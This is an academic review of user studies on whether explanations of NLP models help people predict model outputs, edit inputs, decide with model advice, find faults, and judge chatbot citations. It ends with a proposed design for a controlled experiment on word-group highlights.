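Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output after seeing explanations, and it is easy to measure badly. If people see a coloured version of the text they have to judge, they may be able to read the model's output from the colours. If the model is usually right, they can also do well by ignoring the display and judging the text themselves.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews, and another predicted income from a table of personal details. Each model was wrong on half of its test cases, so a student who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%.

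In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the new ones again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an example with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version. They did this before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

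The study covered five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights for five words. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the presence of a certain word almost guarantees the prediction. The prototype method showed the known review that the model treated as most similar. The decision boundary method changed a few words, one at a time, until the prediction flipped. A composite display combined all four. The table gives the results for film reviews, where students had predicted 62.7% of the model's outputs correctly before seeing explanations.

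| Explanation | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) | 95% margin | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | ±9.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | ±9.4 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | ±9.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | ±13.3 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +3.8 | ±11.1 | 4.47 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error are wide enough to allow a real gain of ten points, so the explanations may still have helped with text. LIME did help with the income table, raising correct predictions by 11.3 points. With both kinds of data combined, the prototype method raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points.

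People rated explanations on whether they showed "why the system thought what it did". LIME got the highest rating for film reviews but barely improved people's predictions. Hase and Bansal also compared individual ratings with individual predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction, so they found no evidence that people could tell which explanations would help them.

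One of the failures shows why context matters. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the prediction to negative. LIME had listed all three original words but gave each a weight below 0.04, so a reader would have expected the changes to make no difference. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people saw the explanations. Separate weights for three words give little information about the effect of replacing all three at once.

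Some students also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explained examples when they reached the new ones.

### Changing the output on purpose

People may learn that certain words matter to a model and still be unable to predict its verdict on a whole text. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, therefore gave 173 crowdworkers two tasks for each hotel review. They first guessed whether a classifier had labelled the review genuine or fake, then had three minutes to edit it so that the classifier would become less confident or change its verdict. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but they couldn't change what the review said about the stay.

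People can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, so participants had little reliable judgment of their own, while the BERT classifier in the study was 89.8% accurate. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews to reduce the load on memory. Highlights appeared only in training, but in both training and test reviews, participants could see the classifier's confidence while editing, updated after each edit.

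For BERT, Arora and colleagues compared five groups of about 25 people. One group saw no highlights. Two saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients, which score the words of one particular review. The other two saw highlights from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. This model gave each word a fixed weight, learned from BERT's classifications of about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it matched BERT's classifications on 88.2% of them. One of these two groups also saw a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each class.

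| Display during training | Correct guesses | Verdicts changed in training | Verdicts changed at test | Average fall in confidence at test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Imitating model's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Imitating model's weights and cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

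No display clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit while the highlights were on the screen, but not at test. The weights with cue words had a clear and lasting effect, more than doubling the share of verdicts that people changed at test. The weights alone also seemed to help, but that result was not significant at the 5% level.

People did pay attention to the highlights. With LIME, 67% of their first substitutions were in the most highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% if they had chosen words at random. That was the highest share for any display, yet LIME was the least useful of the four. A display can therefore influence what people do without teaching them anything true about the model.

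The most useful display was also the least sensitive to context, since the imitating model gives a word the same weight in every review. This seems to count against the idea that context-sensitive scores are more informative, but the test favoured fixed weights. People had to apply what they had learned to new reviews without highlights, and a score that is correct in one review may not hold in the next. The cue words also suggested what to add, which a heatmap of existing words can't do. A model with fixed weights could reproduce most of BERT's predictions on this task, so combinations of words probably mattered less than they would for reviews full of negation. None of the displays scored word groups, so the study can't show whether such scores would have helped. It does suggest that context-sensitive displays should be expected to outperform a plain list of words.

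The group without highlights also had a useful tool, because everyone could edit a review and see the new result. The highlights therefore had to add to what participants could learn from editing. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 versions of the texts.

### Deciding with the model's help

When a model gives advice, people need to know when to reject it. Studies before 2020 often found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but the models in those studies were typically much better at the task than people were. In one study on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the model's help, but they would have reached 87.0%, the model's own accuracy, by accepting all of its recommendations.

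Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks where people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed the task in each condition. The model judged 42 of 50 reviews correctly, and people earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

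Some participants worked alone, and others saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, these were mostly LIME highlights, though one group saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand. For the law questions, the explanations were short written arguments.

On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Adding highlights for the recommended class gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations also made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the book reviews or the law questions.

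The overall figures hide two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An invented example shows how these effects can cancel. Suppose people without explanations answer correctly on 95% of the 42 reviews that the model gets right and 60% of the 8 that it gets wrong:

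$$42 \times 0.95 + 8 \times 0.60 = 44.7$$

If explanations make them more willing to accept its advice, the two rates might change to 97% and 50%:

$$42 \times 0.97 + 8 \times 0.50 = 44.7$$

People get the same number right, but with the explanations they miss 50% of the model's errors instead of 40%. If people are there to catch those errors, the explanations have made the system worse.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw highlights for its recommended class were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this happened because most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

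The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both classes, either every time or only when the model's confidence was low. In the low-confidence cases, people agreed with the model less often when they saw the evidence for both classes, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

People's satisfaction was again a poor measure of how much a display helped them. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the phrases did not significantly improve accuracy.

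### Finding faults in the model

The evidence on finding faults comes mainly from case studies, in which a few experts use a tool and describe what they discover. *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The tool draws the attention weights that link words in one sentence to words in the other. Users can change a word, an attention weight or the predicted label and see the effect on the rest of the model.

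In one example, the first sentence describes a woman in a green jacket drinking tea, and the second describes her drinking green tea. The model wrongly classified the second sentence as following from the first. The attention display showed a link between the two uses of "green", although one refers to the jacket and the other to the tea. When an expert set the weight of that link to zero, the model gave the correct answer.

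Another example involved a child making a snowball from "a large pile of snow". The model correctly predicted that an almost identical sentence followed from this one, but its prediction changed when "heap" replaced "pile". The attention display showed that the two words were poorly aligned. Correcting the alignment moved the prediction only to the boundary between the wrong and right answers, so attention was at most part of the problem. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's vectors for the two words were not similar enough.

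These edits are stronger evidence about the model than a heatmap alone, because the analyst changes something inside the network and observes the result. They don't show that the display caused the discovery. Two language researchers had helped design NLIZE over about seven months, so they already knew how to use it and what to look for. Liu and colleagues then collected feedback from nine others, and the five with a background in language processing each had 30 minutes to try the tool. All of them found it convenient for experiments, but nobody did the same work without it for comparison. An expert who typed in sentence pairs and read the predictions might have noticed the problem with "green" just as quickly.

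*Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models* (Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that displays one word's contributions across a dataset. Users search for a word and get a plot of its SHAP values in every text and a list of the passages where it occurs, so they can tell whether a strange score in one review is part of a pattern.

The researchers tested the tool themselves on a film review classifier. The classifier was about 94% accurate on reviews containing gender-related words, but "women" appeared among the strongest signs of a negative review. The plot showed that the word pushed the prediction toward negative in most of the reviews that contained it, even though the passages were not always negative. In reviews that the model wrongly classified as negative, "women" and "men" had different patterns of scores. When the researchers replaced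 "people" with "women" in a short, positive sentence about people in a film, the prediction became negative.

That replacement confirms the effect in only one sentence. Their second case compared two models that detect toxic comments, one of which had been trained to reduce bias about identity. The scores for "gay" were closer to neutral in that model. This is a useful check because the difference between the models was known in advance, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the tool helps people find faults they didn't expect.

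The case studies of LSTMVis and DeepNLPVis can show that a fault exists and that someone found it using the tool, but not how many people would have found it with a simpler tool, or how many hours they would have spent on meaningless patterns. Papers are also more likely to report successful cases than searches that found nothing.

A controlled study could give 40 analysts the same classifier with a planted fault. Half would use the tool, and half would have only a search box and a way to edit texts and rerun the model. The researchers would count how many people in each group found the fault within an hour, and how many reported faults that weren't there.

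### Explanations written by a model

ELIA, which pairs heatmaps with model-written explanations, is meant for non-specialists. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* reports a study in which 18 computer science undergraduates spent about an hour with the tool's three analysis pages. The heatmap of token contributions got a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest score in the study.

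The students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices scored 0.95 on average, people with some experience of language models scored 0.98, and experts scored 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant. The paper presents this as a sign that ELIA reduced barriers to comprehension.

The study can't establish this, because every student saw the written explanations. A group that used the same pages without them would have shown whether the text helped. The questions may have been easy enough to answer from the visualisations alone, and nearly everyone scored close to perfect, which left little room for experience to make a difference. With only 18 people, a correlation also has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level.

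ELIA checks an explanation by having Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model that wrote it, list the factual claims in the text. A program compares the numerical claims with the stored data, and the same model judges whether claims about meaning are plausible. Across three attribution methods, 181 of 204 claims passed, or about 89%.

Some claims pass for weak reasons. In an example about the capital of France, the explanation included the claim that the token "of" helped the model identify the context and answer "Paris". The checker accepted this claim because the token's average score of 0.15 was above a threshold of 0.08. This showed that the score was high, but it didn't test whether the token had the claimed effect. Removing "of" and running the model again would have tested this more directly.

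### Highlights and sources in chatbot answers

People who use a chatbot usually want to know whether an answer is true, and many chatbots cite sources to help them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even if the citations were random. They trusted answers less when they checked the citations. Participants decided whether to check, so some may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

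A more detailed display can make people more cautious about a model's answers without much changing how they use them. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks an answer about research papers into claims and compares them with claims and evidence in the sources. In a study, 26 researchers used both this interface and ordinary citations. They trusted the answers less with PaperTrail, but edited the model's text in much the same way with both. Time pressure, slow responses and a complicated interface kept them from making much use of the extra information.

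*HoT* (2025) found that highlighting facts from the question in a model's written reasoning helped people check answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster. The paper reports people's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers, and relates its findings to evidence that misleading citations lead people to trust wrong answers. It still estimates that highlights improve accuracy over whole datasets of real questions. This estimate depends on how often the model is right, because a display that makes people accept more answers will look better when most of the answers are correct.

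None of these three studies tested contributions computed from the model, such as those ContextCite produces. The findings about trust probably apply to these contributions too, since readers see a marked passage in either case, but this needs to be tested separately.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested whether a written description of the text with the highest contribution helped to predict a language model's answers to altered questions. Contributions for whole sentences helped most among the attribution-based explanations. Having a language model rewrite the evidence as fluent prose gave only very small gains. However, GPT-5-mini made the predictions instead of people. A program can test many designs cheaply, but it reads scores as text, so it can't misjudge colours the way people did in the study by Jacovi and colleagues.

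### A sound test of a context-sensitive display

Chen and colleagues had crowdworkers guess a model's prediction for a review from each method's top word or phrase. This came close to testing whether word groups help people, but the word or phrase came from that same review, so it could give the answer away. The methods also differed in how they calculated scores, not only in whether they scored groups.

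A better test would randomly assign people to three groups, all studying the same film reviews with the classifier's predictions. One group would see no explanation, another would see a heatmap of single-word contributions, and the third would see marked word groups with their joint contributions. Both displays should use the same target score and replacement, and mark the same number of words, so that the grouping is the only difference. Given the results of Arora and colleagues, a fourth group that sees a fixed list of influential words would be worth adding.

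Researchers should first check that the contributions are faithful. Otherwise, if the display doesn't help, they won't know whether the scores were wrong or people failed to learn from them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) offers a way to study how incorrect scores affect what people learn. Participants predicted a simulated classifier's output from heatmaps whose overlap with the correct region was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps covered charts of values over time, but researchers could do the same with text by planting a rule about two words and marking the wrong words in some reviews.

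Participants could study 30 reviews in blocks of five. After each block, they would predict the output for ten unseen reviews, without explanations. In 40 of the 60 unseen reviews, the deciding words should interact strongly, as in "not bad", while in the other 20, single words should be enough to predict the output. The unseen reviews should also contain new combinations, so that someone who saw "not bad" in training has to predict the effect of "not dull". *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanation methods, similarly makes its test questions differ from the explained ones, because a predictor could otherwise do well by comparing new cases with old ones, without understanding the model.

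The classifier should be wrong on half of the unseen reviews in each set, as in Hase and Bansal's study, so that people who simply judge the reviews well would score about 50%. If the test instead asks what happens after an edit, the edit should not delete a marked word or group, because people could read the answer from the leave-one-out and leave-n-out scores.

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their choice of main outcome and their rules for excluding participants. The main outcome would be the difference in correct predictions between the word-group and single-word displays on the 40 reviews with interactions. Otherwise, they could compare several outcomes and report whichever favoured the new display.

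The number of participants depends on how large an improvement would matter. Suppose people predict about 60% of the outputs correctly, and their underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. Chance on 40 reviews adds a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 / 40 = 0.006$, so the total variance is $0.006 + 0.08^2 = 0.0124$. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points at the 5% level, each group needs about

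$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.0124}{0.05^2} \approx 78$$

people, or 234 for three groups. To detect a difference of 10 points, about 20 people per group would be enough.

If the word-group display helps on reviews with interactions but not on the 20 without them, people have probably learned something about how the model combines words. If it helps equally on both sets, the cause may be something simpler, such as larger marks that are easier to notice. If both displays improve on no explanation by the same amount, single-word heatmaps are enough for this task, and measuring groups isn't worth the extra computation.
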